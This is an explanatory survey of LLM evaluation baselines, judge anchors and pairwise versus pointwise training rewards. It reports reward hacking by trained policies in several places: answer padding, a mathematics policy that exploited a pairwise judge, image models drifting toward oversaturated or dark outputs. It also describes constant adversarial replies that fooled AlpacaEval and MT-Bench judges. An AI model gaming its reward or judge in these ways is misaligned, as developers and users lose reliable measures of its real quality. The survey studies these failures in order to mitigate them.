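A baseline can also be too strong if it already includes some of what the researchers want to measure. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, and the usual baseline is a direct answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" answer.

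They compared two baselines. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after 16 more tokens, so it had no room to reason.

With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought on competition mathematics against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. When asked for the answer alone, it still wrote a long answer to 79% of the questions. If those long answers were as good as chain-of-thought answers, chain-of-thought could improve results only on the other 21%. The expected gain would then be 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

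When 29 open models were compared in pairs, switching the baseline reversed which model gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark, while changing the prompt's template did so in only 4% to 8%. The baseline could also change the sign of an effect. On school mathematics, showing models five example problems with answers but no working lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points under the requested baseline and raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples almost stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, which lowered accuracy only under the requested baseline, where they had been free to reason.

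Both baselines are valid: the requested one measures what a user gains by adding an instruction to reason, and the forced one measures what written reasoning adds to an answer without any. Problems arise when a team measures with one and deploys with the other. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models. If the team chose them by their gains over the forced baseline but would otherwise simply ask them for the answer, it would lose 13.1 points per chosen model on competition mathematics, compared with choosing by the requested baseline. A naive baseline should therefore be what the system would otherwise do.

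### One opponent for every model

Public benchmarks for open-ended answers often measure a win rate against one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts and uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. Arena-Hard is similar. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own solution, then compares the two models' answers on a five-point scale. It compares them twice, in opposite orders, because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

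Using a fixed opponent saves a lot of work. Comparing 22 models in every possible pair takes 231 comparisons per prompt, while comparing one of them with each of the others takes 21. But it lets a developer choose an opponent that makes its model look good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a system that is 0.2 points better than its closest rival beats that rival 55% of the time. Against an old model 3 points behind the rival, it wins 96% of the time. The developer can announce the 96% without mentioning that the rival would win 95% against the same old model.

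Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval prompts 20 times, using each model in turn as the opponent. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. These measures are strict, since two neighbours that swap places count as two changes.

Xu and colleagues attribute the shifts to inconsistent judging. When GPT-4 Turbo compared three models' answers to the same prompt, its preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts. For example, it might form a cycle by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was over 20%, and the order of the answers affected its verdicts on nearly every prompt. Averaged over all prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts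 contained no complete cycle.

However, a ranking can depend on the opponent even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts. Model A scores 2 on both, while model B scores 5 on the first and 0 on the second. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these average win rates:

| Opponent's score on both prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 12% | 37% |

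The steady model scores higher than the model with one excellent answer against a weak opponent but lower against a strong one, so some of the shifts Xu and colleagues found may have nothing to do with the judge.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model meets every other. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The small gain suggests that AlpacaEval's usual opponent already put most models in roughly the right order. A variant with fewer matches pairs each new model with opponents near its apparent level, which takes about five matches on a leaderboard of 20.

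### Why the strongest model is a poor yardstick

Some models make much less reliable fixed opponents than others. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as the fixed opponent, or anchor, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They compared each resulting ranking with the ranking from comparing all pairs of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model, and the worst was o3, the strongest in the set. Of the 231 pairs of models, the ranking based on Gemma put about 5 in the wrong order, and the ranking based on o3 about 21. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did almost as badly as o3 as an anchor.

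On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts couldn't be used to rank its opponents. A prompt helps separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor, the model both are compared with. On average, this happened on 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor and on 61% with o3-mini, the most informative anchor.

The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting that edge reliably takes about 617 such prompts. That requires 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

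The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Changing the judge moved the correlation with human rankings by up to 0.18, while changing the anchor moved it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding a shared anchor where possible. A new training method, for instance, can be compared directly with the existing method it modifies. If a leaderboard needs an anchor, a trial on ten prompts is enough to rule out the worst candidates. The anchor also has to change as models improve, because a model that is average today will soon lose to all the others.

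### Constant answers that won

A well-chosen opponent doesn't help if the judge is easy to fool. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Simple appeals to the judge won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. A text designed to confuse the judge won 76.9%, which rose to 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length because the text was short. The best verified real model at the time had a corrected win rate of 57.5%.

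The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer on its own. This suggests that the weakness did not come from the baseline, and that absolute scoring was no safer.

Researchers have since changed the judges, the opponents and the prompts, so the 2024 scores don't show how current benchmarks would do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five newer judges, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the opponent. But replacing the judge isn't a defence in itself. When Zheng and colleagues adapted their text to two Llama 3 judges, it won 86% of the comparisons scored by the smaller judge and 92% of those scored by the larger one. Rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out improbable text weren't reliable defences either.

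### Weak baselines in published research

Researchers choose the baselines for their own methods, and journals and conferences tend to reward large improvements. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines the consequences in research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. The networks are supposed to be faster than standard numerical methods, so those methods are the baseline.

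They found 82 articles that compared speeds, of which 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard method. They judged each comparison by two rules: the methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for the problem. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 made a fair comparison.

The first rule matters because a standard method can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose it takes 100 seconds to produce a very accurate solution and 1 second to produce a rough one. A neural network that produces an equally rough solution in 2 seconds is 50 times faster than the accurate run, but half as fast as the rough run, which is the fair baseline.

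McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. One reported speed-up of 12 times became a slowdown of between 35 and 500 times. Another speed-up fell from 1,000 times to 7 times, which is still a real advantage. They mostly picked highly cited articles on simpler problems, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also judged for themselves whether the baselines were fair, but they published their reasons for each article.

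Selective reporting adds to the problem. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win, 80% mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim compared them with 60 articles about a type of neural network that experts know to be slower than standard methods, and only 8% of those abstracts mentioned either. They attribute the selective reporting to good intentions as well as bad incentives, since people who hope to find uses for machine learning are less interested in reporting where it fails. Among other remedies, they propose that journals accept studies before the results are known and that experts in the field set the problem and the baseline.

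A baseline can also be weak because of a software bug. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined five methods that combine imitation and reinforcement learning in a single stage. Their reported gains over the standard approach, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, came from bugs in widely used fine-tuning software that had lowered the standard approach's scores. Once the researchers fixed the bugs, the standard approach beat all five methods on problems like those in training. Several papers had relied on the same faulty software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

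### Choosing a reference for training

Subtracting a fixed reference's score from each answer's score does not change the average training update. How good the reference is matters when the reward levels off or depends only on whether the answer beats the reference. Then the policy learns almost nothing if every answer beats the reference, or if none does.

PAR's reward rises fastest when an answer scores the same as the reference. With one reference and a reward of p, the slope is p · (1 − p), which is 0.25 when the scores are equal. The table shows how this affects two answers that score 6 and 7.

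| Reference score | Reward for the 6 | Reward for the 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.072 |
| 6.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.245 |
| 9 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| 12 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The better answer's advantage is almost 60 times as large with a reference of 6.5 as with a reference of 1 or 12. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify a difference of 0.004 but also magnifies any noise in the rewards. LSC is an exception when the reference is too strong, because its slope then approaches 1 instead of 0, so it can use a demanding reference such as the 85th-percentile one described earlier.

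If the reward records only whether an answer beats the reference, a group of answers that all win or all lose contributes no update. When the policy wins half the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are all wins or all losses. At a 90% win rate the share is 43%, and at 99% it is 92%. Questions with right-or-wrong answers have the same problem when they are too easy. *Agentic Proposing* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already solved 89.2% of one set of training problems. At that average, at least 40% of groups of eight would be entirely right and contribute no update. The paper's solution is to generate problems at the edge of the model's ability.

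A reference near the policy's current level thus gives the strongest signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' advice on anchors supports this, though only by analogy, because they were ranking finished models. Training has to distinguish between several answers from one policy, so the reference's score should fall within the range that the policy now gets on that prompt. But close comparisons are also the hardest to judge. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo was inconsistent about twice as often when comparing three similar models as when comparing three clearly different ones. A developer who uses a close reference may need to have the judge compare each pair more than once, in both orders.

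Several references at different levels can cover a wider range. With references at 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5, the average slope for an answer that scores 10.5 is about 0.09, compared with 0.02 for a single reference at 6.5. But the signal is weaker in the middle, where the slope falls from 0.25 to about 0.10. The references have to differ in quality, because ten samples of similar quality mainly reduce noise. Extra references add little computation for a reward model, which can score them once in advance, but a pairwise judge has to make a new comparison for each one.

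A developer could also replace the reference on a schedule, for example by freezing a copy of the policy as the reference and replacing it whenever the new policy's answers reach an 80% win rate against it. If the answers are of even quality, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.16 during each stage, over a gain of about 1.4 points. The policy can't change the reference during a stage because the reference is frozen.

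However, the new reference may already contain an exploit. If the policy has learned to gain 3 points by padding its answers, an honest answer that scored the same as the old reference now scores 3 points below the new one. Its reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the policy has to pad its answers just to match the reference. Before promoting a new reference, the developer should check it with a judge that was not used in training.

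Because preferences can be cyclic, each new policy may beat the one before it and still lose to an early one. Keeping some old references in use guards against this. Xu and colleagues note that the programs that mastered the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 trained against a population of opponents, and that their developers tested them in tournaments against varied rivals.

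## Whether comparisons resist reward hacking better than absolute scores

Experimental results conflict on whether a judge that compares answers is harder to fool than one that scores them one at a time, though many researchers expect it to be. The results conflict partly because the experiments change several things at once.

### Why comparing might help

Judges may rank answers more reliably than they score them. Suppose a judge's strictness varies from one call to the next with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one answer is really half a point better than another. If the judge scores them in separate calls and makes no other errors, the better answer gets the higher score only 64% of the time. If it sees both in one call, the same strictness applies to both and cancels out. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for images, saying that choosing the better of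 two pictures close in quality is easier than giving each a well-calibrated score.

Comparisons can also cancel systematic errors. If a judge overrates bullet points and both answers use them, the error doesn't affect the choice. But if only one answer uses them, the full error remains, and a new exploit always starts out in only some of the answers. Subtracting a group's mean from pointwise scores cancels shared errors just as well, so GRPO already has this benefit.

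A win also earns a reward of at most 1, however much the judge overrates the winner. This limit isn't unique to comparisons, since a score out of 10 is capped too.

Comparisons may have these benefits, but judging every pair takes more compute, and that compute doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders. As a compromise, *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains an image reward model on pairwise preferences and uses pointwise scores to train the policy.

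### How often style changes a verdict

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether pairwise judges are more reliable. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more deferential, with instructions not to change its facts. When the judge compared the pair again, it switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When it scored each answer alone from 1 to 7, the preference flipped only about 9% of the time. Larger judges were no more reliable, with a pairwise rate of 37.8% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 32.8% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

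In another test, both answers in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, which were the only thing the judge was supposed to assess. Pointwise scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, while pairwise judges declared a tie for only 2% to 7%, although they had the option.

Part of the pointwise judges' stability comes from their coarse scale. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly stable but useless. These judges were more discriminating than that. When Tripathi and colleagues gave an assertive tone to answers that broke one or two instructions, pairwise accuracy fell sharply while pointwise accuracy held steady.

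They didn't train any policies on these verdicts, and they left for later work the testing of judges that reason before they decide. Training could undo some of the stability, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group, which would magnify any small gaps left between them.

### A pairwise reward that sped up hacking

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy on pairwise verdicts in an experiment reported in an appendix to their August 2026 debate study. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that was kept frozen. The task was to solve competition mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers used those answers to measure hacking but not to train the policy.

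In the ordinary version, the judge reads one solution and votes several times on whether its final answer is right. The reward is the share of yes votes. In the pairwise version, the judge reads two of the policy's own solutions to the same problem and picks the better one, which earns 1. The other earns 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make it harder to convince the judge that an incorrect one was right.

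The policy trained on pairwise comparisons hacked its reward faster than a single-solution baseline with the same total number of judgements. The comparisons trained the policy efficiently towards solutions the judge favoured, but the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues call the test preliminary. They trained on the whole dataset, with no held-out problems. The baseline used the same data, with seven votes per solution instead of the usual eight, to equalise the number of judgements. They also didn't study the outputs in detail to find out what the policy had exploited.

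The forced choice is a likely explanation. Suppose the policy solves a problem 70% of the time. Two independent solutions are then both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so in 58% of pairs correctness can't decide the winner. The judge has to choose on some other ground, such as how confident the solution sounds. A judge that reads one solution at a time can give two correct solutions full marks, and better presentation then can't raise either score. The single-solution reward was also already between 0 and 1, so the comparison didn't add a bound.

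Giving the judge a critique worked better than giving it a second solution. In the main experiment, where a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts matched the true answers for much longer than without a critic. This worked only with a word limit on the critiques. In early runs without one, the critic's answers grew much longer and the critic won on almost all prompts.

### Why preference models may have larger errors

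A model that learns preferences between pairs may also need more data than one that learns scores, because there are far more pairs than answers. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out the consequences in a simplified case where the true preferences do come from scores:

P(y_i ≻ y_j) = ½ + s_i − s_j

Judges compare each pair n times. An unrestricted preference model estimates each probability from that pair's results alone. A score-based model estimates s_i from every comparison that involves answer i, so it pools much more data. With K answers, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error is no more than

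- √(log(K(K − 1) / δ) / (2n)) for the unrestricted model, and
- √(2(K − 1) · log(2K / δ) / (nK²)) for the score-based model.

With 100 judgements per pair and δ = 0.05, the two error limits are 0.21 and 0.09 for 16 answers, and 0.24 and 0.05 for 64. The ratio of the first limit to the second grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of answers. Larger errors matter because training reinforces the ones that raise the reward.

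Formenti and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument. The formulas give upper limits, not typical errors, and a neural network that learns preferences doesn't treat every pair separately. The example also favours the score-based model by assuming that scores can describe the preferences. If the true preferences form a cycle, a score-based model will get some of them wrong however much data it is trained on.

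The experiments don't settle whether comparisons resist reward hacking better than absolute scores. An ensemble of five preference models disagreed with a language model standing in for human judges on 24.3% of held-out comparisons, but the researchers didn't test a score-based model alongside it.

### A rank that needs no second answer

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the ranking method of Matrenok and colleagues described earlier, is both relative and absolute. It is relative because its reward u is an answer's rank among stored answers from the starting model, and absolute because the training program can set a target for each answer without pairing it with another.

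Setting a target for a single answer requires a number that most methods can't compute. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives

β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = u − β · log Z

DPO avoids Z by subtracting one answer's equation from another's. In QRPO, the starting model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z is the average of e^(u/β) over that range:

Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

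With β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77, so the target probability is ten times the original for a top-ranked answer and about a fifteenth of the original for a median one. An answer at the 77th percentile should stay as likely as before. DPO can be satisfied when both answers in a pair become less likely, but this would miss the target for a good answer.

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, testing each in more than 200 settings. SimPO is a version of DPO that adjusts for length, and REBEL learns from the difference between two answers' rewards. Unlike QRPO and REBEL, DPO and SimPO produced policies with a strong length bias, although SimPO's answers were shorter overall.

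The dividing line is whether a method accounts for the size of the difference between answers, rather than whether its rewards are relative or absolute. DPO and SimPO use only which answer won, so a pair scored 7.1 and 7.0 gets the same label as a pair scored 9 and 2. If longer answers often win narrowly, these labels exaggerate the value of length. REBEL, another relative method, keeps the size of the gap. QRPO also accounts for small differences, giving answers at the 50th and 51st percentiles almost the same target.

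Length is only one exploit, though, and the finding depends on a reward model that isn't badly biased towards length itself. REBEL's approach did worse on a set of programming problems, where it passed 26.1% of tests on average, against 30.2% for DPO and 32.7% for QRPO.

### Win rates in image generation

The strongest results for comparisons come from image generation. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, a judge model compared them in pairs, and each image's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Other runs used pointwise scores from existing reward models instead. All the runs used a version of GRPO.

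The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for how well the images followed 600 test prompts, and scores from two image-quality models that were not used in training.

| Training reward | Following the prompt (0–100) | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

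Training on HPSv2 scores made the images oversaturated, and training on UnifiedReward scores made them unnaturally dark. The images from pairwise training had neither fault. But the quality models also rated the oversaturated and dark images above the originals, so their high ratings for the pairwise run can't rule out hacking. The main evidence against it is how the images look.

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking with pointwise scores to an "illusory advantage", which arises when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores and so magnifies trivial gaps between similar images. But win rates also magnify small gaps. If a judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and GRPO converts these to advantages from −1.53 to +1.53 whether the images are nearly identical or very different. Win rates do limit outliers, since one image with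 an extreme pointwise score in a group of eight can get an advantage of up to 2.65.

The pairwise runs also used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, a related model that reasons before it decides, so a better judge may explain much of the gain in following prompts. The change of judge probably doesn't explain all of the resistance to hacking, because converting the pointwise model's own scores to win rates also reduced the drift towards dark images.

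*ReinDriveGen* (2026) trains a video generator on unusual driving scenes, such as a vehicle rolling over. The paper compared its pairwise reward with a pointwise one and kept the other settings the same. After 200 training steps on each of five scenes, the pairwise reward produced vehicles with better shapes, textures and lighting, while the pointwise reward brought little improvement and sometimes caused visible artefacts. But the comparison is based on example images, and 200 steps may be too few for the policy to learn to exploit the pairwise judge.

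### The same scores turned into ranks

An experiment has to keep the judge the same to isolate the effect of ranking. Niu and colleagues did this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to write, using scores from two existing reward models. They trained with GRPO on either the raw scores or each answer's rank among the policy's current answers. Using ranks instead of raw scores raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 out of 100 with one reward model, and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other.

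They also trained a new judge that reads several answers together and ranks them, and with it the result was 81.3. Changing the judge added more than 6 points, compared with about 1 from changing the arithmetic. The new judge also had different training data, so reading the answers together may not account for the whole gain. Another language model graded the writing, so a policy that had learned to exploit automated judges could also do well on this test.

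On mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a reward based only on ranks averaged 55.5% accuracy, compared with 53.4% under GRPO. But the ranking put correct solutions above incorrect ones and favoured shorter correct solutions, so this gain doesn't come from the judge's comparisons alone.

### Hacking one quality at the expense of others

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, try to stop a policy from improving one quality, such as length, while neglecting the rest. Their method, GPRL, uses a preference model that represents each answer as a point in several planes. If two answers have coordinates (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) in a plane, the comparison score is

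s = a₂ · b₁ − a₁ · b₂

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. Three points spaced around a circle can beat one another in a cycle. The researchers hope that each plane will capture a different quality.

For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers. The training program then

1. averages each answer's comparison scores against the other seven, separately in each plane,
2. subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, again separately in each plane, and
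3. adds up the results, using a weight λ for each plane.

Suppose an exploit improves an answer in one plane and makes it worse in all the others. GPRL gives the exploit a lower advantage than the honest answer if

Σ λ · (loss in each other plane) > λ · (gain in the exploited plane)

With three equally weighted planes, an exploit that gains 1.5 in one and loses 0.8 in each of the other two has a net effect of −0.1, so training discourages it. If it loses only 0.5 in each, the net effect is +0.5 and training encourages it. Training always encourages padding that raises the score in one plane and leaves the other qualities unchanged.

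The condition comes from adding several scores, not from comparing answers. A sum of pointwise scores for accuracy, safety and clarity would reject the same exploits if it had the same gains, losses and weights. Umer and colleagues contrast GPRL with a single score that already rates the exploit higher, but not all single scores do.

In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, and evaluated by its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) and General Preference Optimization (GPO) are earlier methods that learn from win rates or comparison scores.

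| Method | Reward model | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Bradley–Terry scores | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| GPO | Bradley–Terry scores | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPO | Preference model | 39.0% | 3,249 |
| GRPO | Bradley–Terry scores | 41.9% | 1,893 |
| GPRL | Preference model | 56.5% | 1,600 |

GPRL did best by a wide margin. But under SPPO and GPO, replacing the Bradley–Terry scores with the preference model made the answers longer and lowered the win rate, so the preference model alone didn't prevent padding. GPRL's advantage depended on using several planes and standardising them separately. Its win rate was 44.2% with one plane. When all three planes were standardised together, its win rate was 52.3% and its average answer length was 2,104.

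GPRL also has a controller that detects when one plane starts to dominate the differences between answers, then reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. The researchers extended training to five epochs with and without the controller.

| Epoch | Without the controller | With the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| 2 | 55.9% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 51.5% | 56.8% |
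| 5 | 47.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, the win rate fell by 8 points after the second epoch, even though the reward still came from comparisons in several planes. Stopping the study after two epochs would have hidden this decline and made the controller look slightly harmful.

It is unclear how much of the later difference the controller caused. It acts only when its measure of imbalance exceeds 0.2. Without the controller, this measure was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, when the win rates already differed by almost 4 points. Unless the imbalance was higher earlier, chance differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

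### A fixed reference or the policy's own answers

Most of these training experiments compare the policy's answers with one another. QRPO, PAR and InfAlign instead compare them with stored answers from the starting model. A fixed reference lets the reward level off, whereas the policy's own answers improve, or acquire exploits, as the policy trains.

In an earlier example, padding added 3 points to an answer's score under PAR. Suppose each further round adds another 3. The table shows how much the reward rises with each new round of padding, after the previous round has become the policy's usual style.

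| Extra padding | Gain against a fixed, unpadded answer | Gain against the policy's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| First round | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Second round | +0.04 | +0.45 |
| Third round | +0.002 | +0.45 |

If the reward compares each answer with a fixed reference, only the first round of padding raises it much, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards can restore some of the incentive for later rounds. If the reward instead compares the policy's answers with each other, every round of padding is rewarded as much as the first. Errors that the answers share cancel, so the policy gets no credit for padding that all its answers already contain, but it still gets credit for adding more.

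None of these experiments used the same judge and task to compare a fixed reference with the policy's own answers, so the size of the difference in practice is unknown.

### Why the results conflict

The judge's ability to recognize the differences that matter explains why pairwise rewards helped in image generation and hurt in mathematics better than the source of the comparison does, since both experiments used the policy's own outputs. An image judge can see that one picture is too dark or leaves out an object, even if it can't score the fault consistently. The mathematics judge solved only about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it often had to choose between solutions without being able to tell which was right.

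The pairwise reward also replaced different kinds of pointwise reward: in image generation, raw reward-model scores already known to produce hacked images, and in mathematics, a score from a yes-or-no question, which had a clear meaning and a maximum of 1. Limits can protect a pointwise reward from hacking without pairwise judging, as CALIF's floor and ceiling on likelihood did.

Letting the judge avoid a choice might help with close pairs. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a method that shows the judge each pair in both orders and drops tied answers from training. Showing both orders helps with a judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but not with one that favours a confident tone, because the confident answer can win in both orders. The judges whose verdicts flipped 35% of the time had also seen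 every pair in both orders. To prevent padding, the method gives the largest reward to the shortest winning answer rather than relying on comparison.
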